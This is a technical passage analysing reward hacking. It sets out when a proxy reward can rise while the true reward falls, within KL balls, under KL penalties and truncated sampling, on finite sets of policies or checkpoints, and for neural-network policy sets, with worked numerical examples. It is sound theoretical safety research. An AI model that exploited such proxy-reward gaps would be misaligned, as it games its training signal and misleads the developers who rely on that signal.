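A step one tenth as long has about one hundredth of the KL divergence. So for any ε above zero, a short enough version of this step fits inside the ball, and it still raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. At a radius of zero, the ball contains only the base policy, so there is nothing to optimise.

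### Distance and direction

Whether a pair of rewards is hackable depends on the directions in which the policy can move, while a KL limit restricts the distance. In the gradient proof from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a single direction that raises one expected reward and lowers the other is enough for a reversal, however small the open set.

KL does treat directions unequally. For a small change d, the divergence is close to

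½ · Σ d(y)²/p0(y),

so a change in a rare response costs much more than the same change in a common one. Moving 0.1 percentage points of probability from A to B, starting from the base policy above, costs about 0.0000027 nats. Suppose there is also a fourth response, D, which the base policy gives once in a million tries. Moving the same amount from A to D costs about 0.0059 nats, over 2,000 times as much.

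Limiting KL divergence from the pretrained policy is a sensible way to discourage a policy from drifting into strange text. The ball is narrow in the direction of D but still has some width there, so a proxy that is wrong only about D is hackable. The ball has no width in that direction only if the pretrained policy gives D a probability of exactly zero.

### A penalty instead of a fixed limit

In practice most trainers subtract a KL penalty instead of setting a hard limit. The penalty does not avoid the problem, even though the penalised score is not a reward of the kind the theorem covers. The argument for this is an inference from the theorem, and Skalse and colleagues do not state it as a result.

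Consider all the policies that a trainer would count as improvements on the base policy, those for which

J_proxy(π) − β · KL(π‖π0) > J_proxy(π0).

If the proxy is not trivial, some small change to the base policy raises the proxy reward. For small changes in that direction, the gain in proxy reward is proportional to the size of the change, while the penalty is proportional to its square. If the change is small enough, the gain therefore exceeds the penalty, and the new policy has full support and is in the set. The penalised score is continuous at this policy and the inequality is strict, so all sufficiently similar policies are also in the set.

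The set of improvements therefore contains an open subset, so the theorem applies. Unless the two rewards are equivalent or one is trivial, the set contains two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, and both policies beat the base policy on the penalised score. A larger β makes the set smaller, because any policy in it has a divergence of less than its gain in proxy reward divided by β, but the set still contains an open subset for any finite β. In the three-response example, the gain is at most 0.2, so with β = 0.1 the whole set fits in a ball of radius 2 nats.

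The penalised score can also rise while the true reward falls, and a stronger penalty only shortens the steps that have this effect. In the example, the full step raises the proxy by 0.001 and has a divergence of 0.0011 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalised score rises by about 0.0009. With β = 1, it falls slightly, by about 0.0001, but the step one tenth the size raises it by about 0.00009.

A penalty can reverse the order of two policies even when the proxy equals the true reward. Suppose β is 1. A policy that always gives A has a true reward of 1, but its divergence from the base policy is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, so its penalised score is about 0.31. The base policy's true reward and penalised score are both 0.77. Moving from "always A" to the base policy therefore raises the penalised score and lowers the true reward.

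The KL penalty is still useful because it limits how far training moves the policy, but it cannot make a hackable proxy unhackable.

Clipping is another common restraint. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains language models to reason with tools, gives an objective with both a KL penalty and a clipping rule, but sets the penalty's coefficient β to 0 in its experiments. Clipping is meant to keep the ratio between the new and earlier probabilities of each token within a narrow band around 1. Even if clipping enforced this band exactly, the set of policies allowed around a full-support policy would contain an open set, because every token probability could still move up or down a little.

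### Does a language model have full support?

In exact arithmetic, a language model has full support. It computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability after every text. Every response within the length limit, including gibberish, therefore has a positive probability. Sampling at a different temperature doesn't change this, because it only divides the logits by a positive number before the softmax.

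The text that users see often comes from a modified distribution. Developers commonly use truncated sampling, which discards unlikely tokens at each step and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) sets out the main rules:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p.
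- Min-p sampling keeps tokens whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's.
- ε-sampling keeps tokens whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold.

All of these give some tokens a probability of exactly zero, and often only one token survives. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) found that top-p sampling allowed only "is" after "My name" and only "Trump" after "Donald". Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, report that in text sampled from a 9-billion-parameter model, the most probable token alone passed the top-p threshold at 60% of positions. At such a position the truncated policy gives that token probability 1, so it cannot move in any direction.

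Masks have a similar effect. A mask can forbid certain tokens so that the output is, for example, valid code or a permitted label. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026), a dialogue system picks a strategy from a fixed set of labels, then writes an utterance. The trainer computes the old and new strategy probabilities over only the permitted labels, while the utterance can use the whole vocabulary.

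Rounding can also produce zero probabilities. In the 16-bit half-precision format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10^−8, so a token whose logit is more than about 17 below the highest one gets a probability of zero. This matters less during training, because a trainer can compute each log-probability directly from the logits, and it stays finite.

### Truncating the sampler does not truncate the policy

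Truncation removes full support from the ball's centre only if the KL limit applies to the truncated distribution. As *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, top-k sampling truncates the distribution from which training samples are drawn but does not alter the model's own softmax. If the trainer measures KL between the full softmaxes of the trained and pretrained models, the centre has full support and the proof above applies unchanged.

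The difference between the two distributions adds up over a long response. If truncation is the only change to a next-token distribution, the KL divergence of the result from the original is −log(kept mass), where the kept mass is the total probability of the surviving tokens. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.95, this is at most 0.051 nats per token. In one set of experiments by Wang and colleagues, the mean kept mass was 0.99, which corresponds to about 0.01 nats per token. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, truncation therefore produces a divergence of about 10 nats before any fine-tuning, as much as the largest divergence that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for.

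Training on truncated samples does not confine the model to the tokens the sampler keeps, either. Wang and colleagues show that the average update can push the full softmax away from the truncated sampler and onto discarded tokens. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using top-k and top-p sampling with no KL penalty, and counted over-long responses as failures. The entropy of the full softmax, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, rose sharply by step 17, and accuracy on held-out problems was zero by step 50. When they rescaled the trained model's probabilities over the kept tokens to match the sampler, entropy stayed low and accuracy reached about 69% by step 100.

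According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2, MAI-Thinking-1 and MiMo-V2.6 record which tokens the sampler kept and apply the same mask during training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes this as setting the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, but for its own experiments it uses the simpler option of turning truncation off, so that the sampler covers the full vocabulary. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 7 of the 55 systems and public recipes that disclose how they sample during training left a mismatch between sampling and training uncorrected.

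Even a matching mask may not keep the policy's support constant, because under top-k or top-p sampling the kept tokens depend on the current model. A token outside the mask can enter it later if its logit rises relative to the others.

Suppose a policy may give any one or two of the three responses, but not all three. Every such policy has a zero somewhere, so these policies contain no open set, but the pair of rewards is still hackable. A policy that gives A 95% of the time and C 5% of the time earns 0.95 under both rewards. Switching to a policy that always gives B raises the proxy reward to 1 and lowers the true reward to 0.9. Both policies lie within 1.25 nats of the base policy. Zeros make a difference to hackability only if they are in the same places for every policy, as they are when a rule or the base policy itself fixes them.

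### When the base policy has fixed zeros

A policy with finite KL divergence from the base policy can give only responses in the base policy's support, the set of responses that the base policy can give. Some definitions of a KL ball include this condition explicitly. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021), which uses KL balls to describe uncertainty about an environment, requires every member of the ball to assign zero probability wherever the centre does.

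Suppose the base policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, and never gives D. Then no policy in its KL ball gives D, whatever the radius. We can therefore delete D, as we would delete continuations that software forbids, and apply the theorem to the other three responses, where the base policy has full support. In a longer process, we delete every action the base policy never takes and every state it therefore never reaches.

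Two different rewards can be unhackable in a KL ball if the base policy lacks full support. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward on A, B and C but gives D a score of 1,000, when its true reward is 0. The pair is hackable in every KL ball if the base policy produces D once in a million tries. But if the base policy never produces D, the two rewards are equivalent in every KL ball of finite radius, because they differ only on D, which no policy in the ball can produce.

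Removing responses can also eliminate a disagreement. For the original pair, in which the proxy ties A with B, the result depends on which responses the base policy can produce.

| Responses the base policy can give | True rewards | Proxy rewards | Relation inside the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1, 0.9, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | hackable |
| A and B | 1, 0.9 | 1, 1 | proxy is trivial |
| A and C | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | equivalent |
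| B and C | 0.9, 0 | 1, 0 | equivalent |

In all three smaller cases, only one comparison between policies is left, and the proxy either scores the two policies equally or ranks them correctly. The reward pair is therefore unhackable in one of the two uninteresting ways.

Truncation creates only a narrow exception for a language model, because many responses remain possible. An unhackable, non-trivial proxy must still equal a positive constant times the true reward, plus a constant that can differ between prompts, on every response that the base policy can give. If truncation leaves one token at 60% of positions and at least two at the other 40% along every path, there are at least 2^400 possible responses of 1,000 tokens, or more than 10^120.

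There is some reason to think that truncation removes responses a reward model would misjudge. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* cites evidence that low-probability tokens are associated with uncertainty from a model's lack of knowledge, and a reward model may well be unreliable on such text too. But the reward model could also err on the responses that remain, and truncation can discard good responses. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* found it undesirable that strict truncation let a model mention only one person named Donald, though equally strict truncation left only the correct answer when the prompt called for a country's capital.

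The escape also depends on the direction of the divergence. The reversed divergence KL(p0‖p) is infinite if p never gives some response that the base policy gives, but giving new responses doesn't make it infinite. A policy that gives A, B, C and D with probabilities of 49.5%, 29.7%, 19.8% and 1% has a reversed divergence of 0.01 nats from the base policy, which never gives D. With the proxy that scores D at 1,000, moving to this policy raises the proxy reward from 0.77 to about 10.76 and lowers the true reward from 0.77 to about 0.762.

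## Finite policy sets, where further unhackable pairs exist

The theorem for open sets covers every KL ball around a full-support policy, but it does not cover a finite set of policies, because any small enough change to a policy in the set gives a policy outside it. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that if at least two of the policies have different visit counts, then for any true reward there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it. The theorem needs a small correction, and whether fine-tuning ever chooses from a finite set is a separate question.

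### Turning the true reward into its negative

The proof continuously changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every strict ranking of policies. Expected rewards also change continuously along the way, so two policies must tie before their order can reverse. The proof takes the first reward along this path that ties two policies the true reward ranks strictly. No pair has reversed order by that point, but the new tie means this reward is not equivalent to the true reward.

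In the earlier example, the three responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. If the model must always give the same response, there are only three policies. Raising B's score from 0.9 to 1 ties it with A and gives the familiar proxy (1, 1, 0). Lowering B's score to 0 ties it with C and gives the proxy (1, 0, 0). Both proxies are unhackable on these three policies.

The argument works only for a finite set, because otherwise a first tie isn't guaranteed. In an open set, even a slight change in the reward's direction reverses the ranking of some pair of neighbouring policies.

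If the true reward ties two policies with different visit counts, there is a shorter way to construct an unhackable pair. A small enough change to the reward can break the tie while preserving every strict ranking.

The route from the true reward to its negative must also avoid trivial rewards. Multiplying the true reward by a factor that falls steadily from 1 to −1 does not work, because all policies tie when the factor reaches 0. Rewards form a space of |S|·|A| dimensions, and the trivial ones form a subspace of it. This subspace can block every route only if it has exactly one dimension fewer than the whole space, just as a wall can divide a room but a thin rod cannot. Skalse and colleagues calculate that it always has at least two fewer, so some route avoids it.

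### Policies on a line

This calculation is wrong when the set has only two policies. A reward is then trivial exactly when it gives both policies the same value. This condition is a single linear equation, so the trivial rewards do form a hyperplane, with the true reward on one side and its negative on the other.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* supplies the missing condition, which is that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. To see why the condition is necessary, suppose they do lie on a line, and let π₁ and π₂ be two policies in the set with different visit counts f₁ and f₂. The visit counts of any policy π in the set are then f₁ + c·(f₂ − f₁) for some number c that depends on π. By linearity,

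J(π) = J(π₁) + c · ( J(π₂) − J(π₁) ).

The numbers c are the same for every reward, so the ranking depends only on the sign of J(π₂) − J(π₁). If this difference is positive, policies with a larger c rank higher. If it is negative, the ranking reverses, and if it is zero, all the policies tie. Two non-trivial rewards therefore either agree on every comparison or disagree on every comparison that isn't a tie.

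If three policies in the set are not on a line, a trivial reward must satisfy two independent equations. The space of trivial rewards then has at least two fewer dimensions than the space of all rewards, and the 2022 proof works as written.

The omission, which the paper describes as minor, leaves the main conclusions of the 2022 work intact, but the excluded cases include some natural ones. Any two policies lie on a line, and so do all policies for a prompt with only two possible responses, which is why removing one response from the three-response example never left an interesting unhackable pair.

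### When the true reward has ties

Under Theorem 2, the new reward may rank one policy above another even when the true reward ranks them equally. A simplification is harder to find because it must preserve these ties. Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues gives a test for whether a non-trivial simplification exists.

Let k be the number of independent directions in which the visit counts of the policies differ, and let t be the number of independent directions in which policies with equal true reward differ. A simplification must keep every existing tie, so it has to be constant along those t directions. This leaves k − t dimensions of rewards to choose from. With two or more, one can turn the true reward into its negative without passing through a trivial reward, and the first new tie gives a simplification. With only one, the available rewards are multiples of the true reward, and none of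 those is a non-trivial simplification. The condition is therefore

t ≤ k − 2.

The printed theorem counts linearly independent visit-count vectors instead of the directions in which they differ. That count is always k + 1, so the printed condition amounts to t ≤ k − 1, which is too weak. Suppose the policies are "always A", "always B" and "always C", and the true reward is 1 for A and B and 0 for C. Then k = 2 and t = 1, so the printed condition holds. But a simplification would have to keep A and B tied and add another tie, which would tie all three.

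The same slip affects Corollary 3 of the 2022 paper, which states that a non-trivial simplification exists whenever a finite set has at least two policies and no two of them have the same true reward. With exactly two policies, there is only one pair to tie, and tying it makes the reward trivial. Adding the condition that the visit counts do not all lie on a line makes the corollary correct. The published correction concerns Theorem 2. These checks of Theorem 3 and Corollary 3 are inferences from the definitions, not published results.

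The cleaning robot shows that a useful proxy can exist even when no simplification does. If the robot must follow a fixed list of rooms, its eight policies are the corners of a cube with one dimension per room. With a true reward of 1 per room, cleaning only the attic, only the bedroom or only the kitchen all tie. A simplification must keep these ties, so one that scores rooms separately must give every room the same score, which makes it a multiple of the true reward. The proxy that ignores the kitchen is still unhackable. It ties some lists that the true reward ranks, but it is not a simplification because it breaks the tie between cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen, ranking the attic higher.

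### Four policies in two states

Skalse and colleagues work through a small example by computer. An agent is in state 0 or state 1 and chooses at each step which of them to be in next. It starts in either with probability one half, and γ is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies, with these visit counts:

| Policy | Stay in 0 | Move from 0 to 1 | Move from 1 to 0 | Stay in 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
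| always go to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| always go to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four policies have 24 possible strict orderings, but a reward function can produce only 12. In each of the 12, exactly two of the six pairs can tie without making the reward trivial. Tying any three policies ties the fourth as well.

The visit counts explain these numbers. For every reward,

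J(switch) = 2 · J(go to 0) + 2 · J(go to 1) − 3 · J(stay).

The expected rewards of three policies therefore determine the fourth's. For example, if staying beats both always going to 0 and always going to 1, it must also beat switching, which rules out several orderings.

The four policies are points in a plane, and a reward ranks them by how far they lie along some direction. As this direction turns through a full circle, each of the six pairs ties twice, at opposite directions. No two of the lines joining the points are parallel, so the 12 ties occur at different directions and divide the circle into 12 sectors. Each sector corresponds to one ordering, and one pair ties at each of its two edges.

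One ordering, from lowest to highest, is "go to 0", "stay", "go to 1", "switch". Skalse and colleagues tie the lowest two with a reward of 0 for staying in 0, 3 for moving from 0 to 1, 2 for moving from 1 to 0 and 1 for staying in 1. The four policies then earn 1, 1, 3 and 5. The other possible tie is between the top two. The middle two cannot tie, because the formula would then put "switch" on the same side of "stay" as "go to 0", whereas in this ordering "switch" is above "stay" and "go to 0" is below it.

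### A narrowing wedge of proxies

As in the one-prompt proof, only the direction of the centred proxy matters. With three responses, the centred proxies form a plane, so their directions form a circle.

If the policies are "always A", "always B" and "always C", a non-trivial proxy is unhackable when it scores A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C. These proxies fill a 60° wedge, with (1, 1, 0) on one edge and (1, 0, 0) on the other. The true reward is inside the wedge, about 5° from the first edge and 55° from the second. Every proxy strictly inside the wedge is equivalent to the true reward on this set, so only the proxies on the two edges are unhackable but not equivalent to it.

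Each edge also belongs to the neighbouring wedge. The proxy (1, 1, 0) is therefore unhackable with respect to both (1, 0.9, 0) and (0.9, 1, 0), although these two rewards rank A and B in opposite orders. So replacing a proxy with another that is unhackable with respect to it can introduce a reversal with the true reward.

Allowing the model to give each response with probability 0, ½ or 1 adds three policies, each of which chooses between two responses with equal probability. The true reward ranks "always B", at 0.9, above the even mix of A and C, at 0.5. An unhackable proxy that scores A at 1 and C at 0 must therefore score B at least 0.5, which narrows the wedge to 30°.

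The same reasoning works when probabilities are multiples of 1/N. Suppose a proxy scores A at 1, B at x and C at 0. If we move q/N of probability to B, taking p/N from A and the rest from C, the true reward changes by (0.9q − p)/N and the proxy reward by (xq − p)/N. These changes have opposite signs exactly when p/q lies strictly between 0.9 and x, so the proxy is unhackable if no fraction with a denominator of at most N does.

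| Steps of probability | Unhackable scores for B | Width of wedge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 60° |
| 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | 30° |
| 1/5 | 4/5 to 1 | 10.9° |
| 1/10 | 8/9 to 1 | 5.8° |
| 1/11 | 8/9 to 10/11 | 1.1° |
| 1/100 | 89/99 to 82/91 | 0.1° |

The proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable for steps of 1/10 and hackable for steps of 1/11. In the second case, the model can give A with probability 10/11 and C with probability 1/11, which earns about 0.909 under both rewards. Switching to "always B" raises the proxy reward to 1 and lowers the true reward to 0.9. With steps of 1/10, the nearest equivalent is to give A 90% of the time and C 10% of the time. That policy earns exactly 0.9 in true reward, the same as "always B", so there is no reversal. (The proxy breaks this tie, so it is no longer a simplification.)

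As the steps get smaller, fractions approach 0.9 from both sides, and in the limit only x = 0.9 remains. The theorem for open sets gives this result directly.

Joar Skalse thinks the finite result is unlikely to be very helpful in practice, because it essentially relies on changing the true reward slightly to get a proxy that is almost the same on the given policies. This fairly describes the fine sets in the table. In a coarse set, the proxy can be quite different from the true reward, as (1, 0, 0) is. But to know that this proxy is safe, a designer must already know that A is the best response and that no policy in the set gives up A in return for less C. The proof of Theorem 2 doesn't help find a proxy either, because it starts from the true reward.

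### Deterministic responses

If a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, and responses have a maximum length, then only finitely many policies are possible. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, is one way to get such a model. The policies must be exactly deterministic, because the set of nearly deterministic policies contains an open set.

Deterministic policies do not fit inside a small KL ball. If π always gives response y, the sum that defines the divergence has only one non-zero term, and

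KL(π‖π0) = −log π0(y).

If the base policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, the policies that always choose A, B or C have KL divergences from it of 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61 nats, respectively. A ball with a radius below 0.69 nats therefore contains no deterministic policies, and a ball with a radius of 1 nat contains only one, "always A".

A deterministic policy's KL divergence from the base policy is much larger for long responses. If the base policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 90%, a policy that always produces that response has a divergence of about 105 nats. To stay within 10 nats, the tokens would need a geometric mean probability of about 99%. For any one prompt, a ball of radius K contains at most e^K deterministic policies, since each needs a response with a base probability of at least e^−K. At 6 nats, the limit is about 400 policies.

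A developer could instead limit the KL divergence of the sampled policy during training and switch to greedy decoding afterwards. The limit then does little to constrain the model that people use. Suppose the base policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 41%, 40% and 19%, and training changes them to 40%, 41% and 19%. The divergence is only about 0.00025 nats, and the true reward of the sampled responses falls by 0.001. If each response is a single token, greedy decoding switches from always giving A to always giving B, and its true reward falls by 0.1.

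Determinism also helps less when there are many prompts, because a model can respond differently to each one. Suppose eleven equally common prompts each have three responses with the same rewards as A, B and C. One deterministic policy gives the A response to ten prompts and the C response to the last. Its average reward is 10/11 under both the true reward and the proxy (1, 1, 0). Another policy gives the B response to all eleven, and averages 0.9 under the true reward and 1 under the proxy. The two rewards therefore rank the policies in opposite orders, as before, with the fraction of prompts in place of the probability of a response. With N such prompts, the unhackable proxies that score responses the same way on every prompt are those in the table for steps of 1/N. So even a proxy that ranks the responses to each prompt correctly can be hackable on a model's deterministic policies.

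### Choosing among checkpoints

A developer who saves 20 checkpoints (copies of the model) during training and releases the one with the highest proxy reward is choosing from a finite set of policies. All 20 can lie inside a small KL ball, and none needs to be deterministic, so this case is more realistic than greedy decoding.

By the corrected Theorem 2, some interesting unhackable proxy exists for these checkpoints unless they all lie on a line. The developer's own proxy may not be one, because it must not reverse the true reward's ordering of any of the 190 pairs of checkpoints. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, for example, the proxy would put two checkpoints from after the gold reward's peak in the wrong order.

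A finite set makes it possible to check whether a pair is unhackable, since people can evaluate 20 checkpoints but not every policy in a ball. Once they have measured the true reward of all 20, though, they can use those measurements to pick the best one and no longer need the proxy for this choice.

The checkpoints also come from training on the proxy, and choosing among them does not restrain that training. A proxy could rank all 20 correctly even if every one is worse than the base policy. To rule this out, the set must also include the base policy.

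Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, prove a guarantee for the smallest case, a set containing only a reference policy and one optimised policy. Their method starts with a human-written proxy and trains a policy on it. People compare this policy's behaviour with the reference policy's, and the method learns a correction from these comparisons, adds it to the proxy and repeats the process. If two successive rounds produce the same optimised policy, then under some strong assumptions the repaired proxy and the true reward are unhackable on the set containing that policy and the reference policy.

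The proof uses regret, which measures how much worse the actions in an episode are than the best available actions. The optimised policy has no regret under the repaired proxy, so none of its episodes has more proxy regret than any episode of the reference policy. The proof assumes that people have compared every such pair of episodes, that they judge correctly by true regret, and that the repaired proxy matches all their judgements. It follows that none of the optimised policy's episodes has more true regret than any episode of the reference policy, so the optimised policy is at least as good under the true reward. It is also at least as good under the proxy, because it is optimal for the proxy.

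Any two policies lie on a line, so this result belongs to the case that the correction to Theorem 2 excludes. It amounts to a single comparison, and it doesn't cover policies between or near the two. In the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, training new policies on the repaired proxy usually worked well. In a simulation of insulin treatment, though, performance eventually deteriorated when training ran for much longer than it had during the repair. (The experiments also used simulated preferences based on total reward, with some noise, so they do not meet the assumptions of the proof.)

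The assumptions would be especially hard to satisfy for a language model with a full-support reference policy. Such a policy sometimes gives the best possible response to a prompt, so the optimised policy would have to match that response every time. People would also have to compare the optimised policy's output with every response the reference policy can give.

### Finite-precision weights

In a sense, every real model also has a finite policy set. A computer stores each weight of a network in a fixed number of bits, often 16, so a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(112 billion) possible settings. The policies that a computer can store therefore contain no open set, whether or not a continuous family of networks would.

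Restricting parameters to discrete steps avoids the open-set theorem only on a technicality. Suppose a toy model has one logit for each of A, B and C, adjustable only in steps of 0.001. If the base policy's probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, the smallest possible change in policy has a KL divergence of about 0.00000008 nats. A KL ball with a smaller radius contains only the base policy, so every reward is trivial on it.

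A slightly larger ball contains a reversal. Lowering the logit of A by one step and raising the logit of B by two changes the probabilities to about 49.945%, 30.057% and 19.998%. The proxy reward rises by 0.00002 and the true reward falls by 0.000037, at a divergence of about 0.00000085 nats. A model with billions of weights can presumably make much finer adjustments, so rounding would prevent reversals only at even smaller radii.

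## Infinite policy sets with no open subset: neural networks and the KL-optimal path

A language model is a neural network that computes a vast number of token probabilities from a much smaller number of weights. The set of policies that one network can represent is infinite but contains no open subset, so Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues does not cover it. This objection is more serious than the one about finite-precision weights, because it would hold even if computers stored weights exactly.

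Order reversals are almost as hard to avoid in such a set. But two rewards can now agree near the base policy and disagree further away, so the radius of a KL ball can matter.

### More probabilities than weights

With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each next-token distribution has 50,256 free numbers. There are about 2.5 billion two-token contexts, so a table of the distributions for those contexts alone has about 127 trillion free numbers. The tables that a network with 7 billion weights can represent form a surface of at most 7 billion dimensions within that space. Such a surface contains no open set, just as a sheet of paper contains no solid ball.

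The design of the final layer imposes a further limit, which Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, named the softmax bottleneck. The network turns each context c into a vector h of d numbers, and it stores another vector w of d numbers for each token x. The logit of x after c is the dot product of the two:

logit(x | c) = h(c) · w(x).

The matrix of logits, with a row for each context and a column for each token, has rank (the number of linearly independent rows) at most d. To turn logits into log-probabilities, the softmax subtracts a constant from each row, with a different constant allowed for each. This raises the rank by at most one, so the matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1, as *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) also shows. Yang and colleagues concluded that if the log-probabilities of real text have rank above d + 1, no choice of weights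 can reproduce them, however powerful the rest of the network is.

The smallest example has d = 1, two prompts and three responses. All the log-odds on the second prompt are then the same multiple of those on the first. If the odds on the first prompt are 4 to 1 for A over C and 2 to 1 for B over C, the odds on the second can be 16 to 1 and 4 to 1, but never 16 to 1 and 5 to 1. With d = 4,096 and very many contexts, the bottleneck leaves about 4,096 of 50,256 dimensions per context, or 8%.

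Yang and colleagues proposed averaging several softmaxes, which removes the limit on rank but still leaves the network with too few weights for its policies to contain an open set. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes the standard softmax as still the most popular choice for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Freezing the final layer restricts the set of policies further. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses the fact that a model's outputs all lie on a high-dimensional ellipse whose shape depends on that layer's weights.

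Whole responses also seem to vary in fewer ways than the number of tokens suggests. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built matrices with a row for each opening text and columns for the possible next tokens after many continuations. Low-rank matrices approximated these well in a wide range of models, and the single-token bottleneck did not explain the result. The researchers could also generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. These results are evidence that a model's behaviour in one context is linked to its behaviour in others, but they don't prove that the set is thin, because a matrix can be close to low rank and still have full rank, and the researchers could measure only small parts of the full matrix.

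The objection fails on a small enough task. If there are at most d contexts and their vectors h are linearly independent, the final layer alone can produce any set of logits for them. For example, suppose a model with d = 4,096 and a trainable final layer answers 4,000 multiple-choice questions with a single token each. Its policies on those questions then contain an open subset, so the theorem applies directly. Tasks with longer responses soon involve more than d contexts.

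The bottleneck also does not restrict which token is most probable. *Lost in Backpropagation* concludes that greedy decoding is unaffected in theory, so a very thin set of policies can still include very different behaviour.

### Two infinite sets

Skalse and colleagues did not classify infinite sets without an open subset, but they gave two examples to show that some of these sets allow a nontrivial unhackable proxy and others do not. Both examples use three policies and a proxy that gives the worst two the same reward. If responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, such a proxy gives 1 to A and 0 to both B and C.

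One set contains "always A" and every mixture of "always B" and "always C". All the mixtures have a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward between 0 and 0.9, while "always A" earns 1 under both. The proxy never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies, so it is a non-trivial simplification even though the set is infinite.

The paper gives the same formula for the other set, but its figure shows that the two sets differ. The figure is consistent with a set containing "always B" and every mixture of "always A" and "always C". Switching from "always B" to an even mix of "always A" and "always C" raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 0.9 to 0.5, so the pair of rewards is hackable on this set.

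The set that allows a simplification is disconnected, since no gradual change leads from "always A" to the mixtures of B and C without leaving the set. A network's policies form a connected set because one can change its weights gradually from any setting to any other.

A policy set without a gap can also have an interesting unhackable pair. Take every mixture of A and B together with every mixture of B and C. This set is connected, with a corner at "always B". Under the proxy (1, 1, 0), every mixture of A and B earns 1, and the proxy reward then falls steadily from "always B" to "always C". The true reward falls throughout the path from "always A" to "always C", so there are no reversals and the proxy is again a simplification. This would not be possible on a smooth path, as explained below.

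### Small steps in the weights

Let u and v be the gradients of J_true and J_proxy with respect to the weights. If both are nonzero and point in different directions, some small change to the weights raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. This is the local half of the gradient proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, applied to weights instead of policies. It requires the two expected rewards to be differentiable, but the network doesn't have to be able to represent every nearby policy.

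A 7-billion-weight model could avoid reversals in this way only if two lists of 7 billion numbers were exactly proportional at every setting of the weights. If they aren't proportional at the base policy, every KL ball around it contains a reversal, because the KL divergence shrinks to zero as the step does.

Hacking can be possible even when a model can reach only a very thin set of policies. Suppose a model has only two weights, the logits of A and B relative to C, and uses them for every prompt. With 1,000 prompts, its policies fill only two dimensions out of 2,000. But if the true rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0 on every prompt, and the proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0, the model can still move from probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to 48%, 32.1% and 19.9%. As in the earlier example, this raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

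A thin policy set can help when the proxy's errors differ between prompts. Suppose the proxy scores B at 1 on half of the prompts and at 0.8 on the rest, while B's true reward is always 0.9. The two-weight model gives B equally often on both kinds of prompt, so the errors cancel. The average proxy reward therefore equals the average true reward for every policy the model can represent, and the two rewards are equivalent on those policies.

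Adding one more weight, so that the model has separate logits for B on the two kinds of prompt, is enough to undo this. Starting from probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% on both kinds of prompt, we can raise B's logit by 0.1 where the proxy overrates B and lower it by 0.15 where the proxy underrates B.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of B where the proxy overrates it | 30% | 32.1% |
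| Probability of B where the proxy underrates it | 30% | 26.9% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.770 | 0.7718 |
| Average true reward | 0.770 | 0.7692 |

The average divergence is about 0.0017 nats, so a limited network gives some protection against errors it cannot respond to selectively. Large language models respond differently to very small changes in a prompt, which allows little of this cancellation.

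Experiments by Gao and colleagues confirm that real networks have reversals. Any two of their policies from after the gold reward's peak form one.

### From no reversals to equivalence

The gradient argument leaves open the case where the two gradients point the same way wherever both are non-zero. For the full set of policies, the 2026 proof shows that the rewards are then equivalent, using paths along which the true reward stays constant. Such paths always exist in the full set because the visit counts form a convex set, but a network's policies may not include them.

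The closest published result is in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023), which proves that the policies whose expected reward is at least a given level form a connected set, both for tabular policies and for a class of over-parameterised networks. This does not supply the missing step, because the set of policies whose expected reward exactly equals that level may still be disconnected. For example, −x² is at least −1 on the whole interval from −1 to 1, but equals −1 only at the two ends. The result also does not cover networks with too few weights, which are the case at issue.

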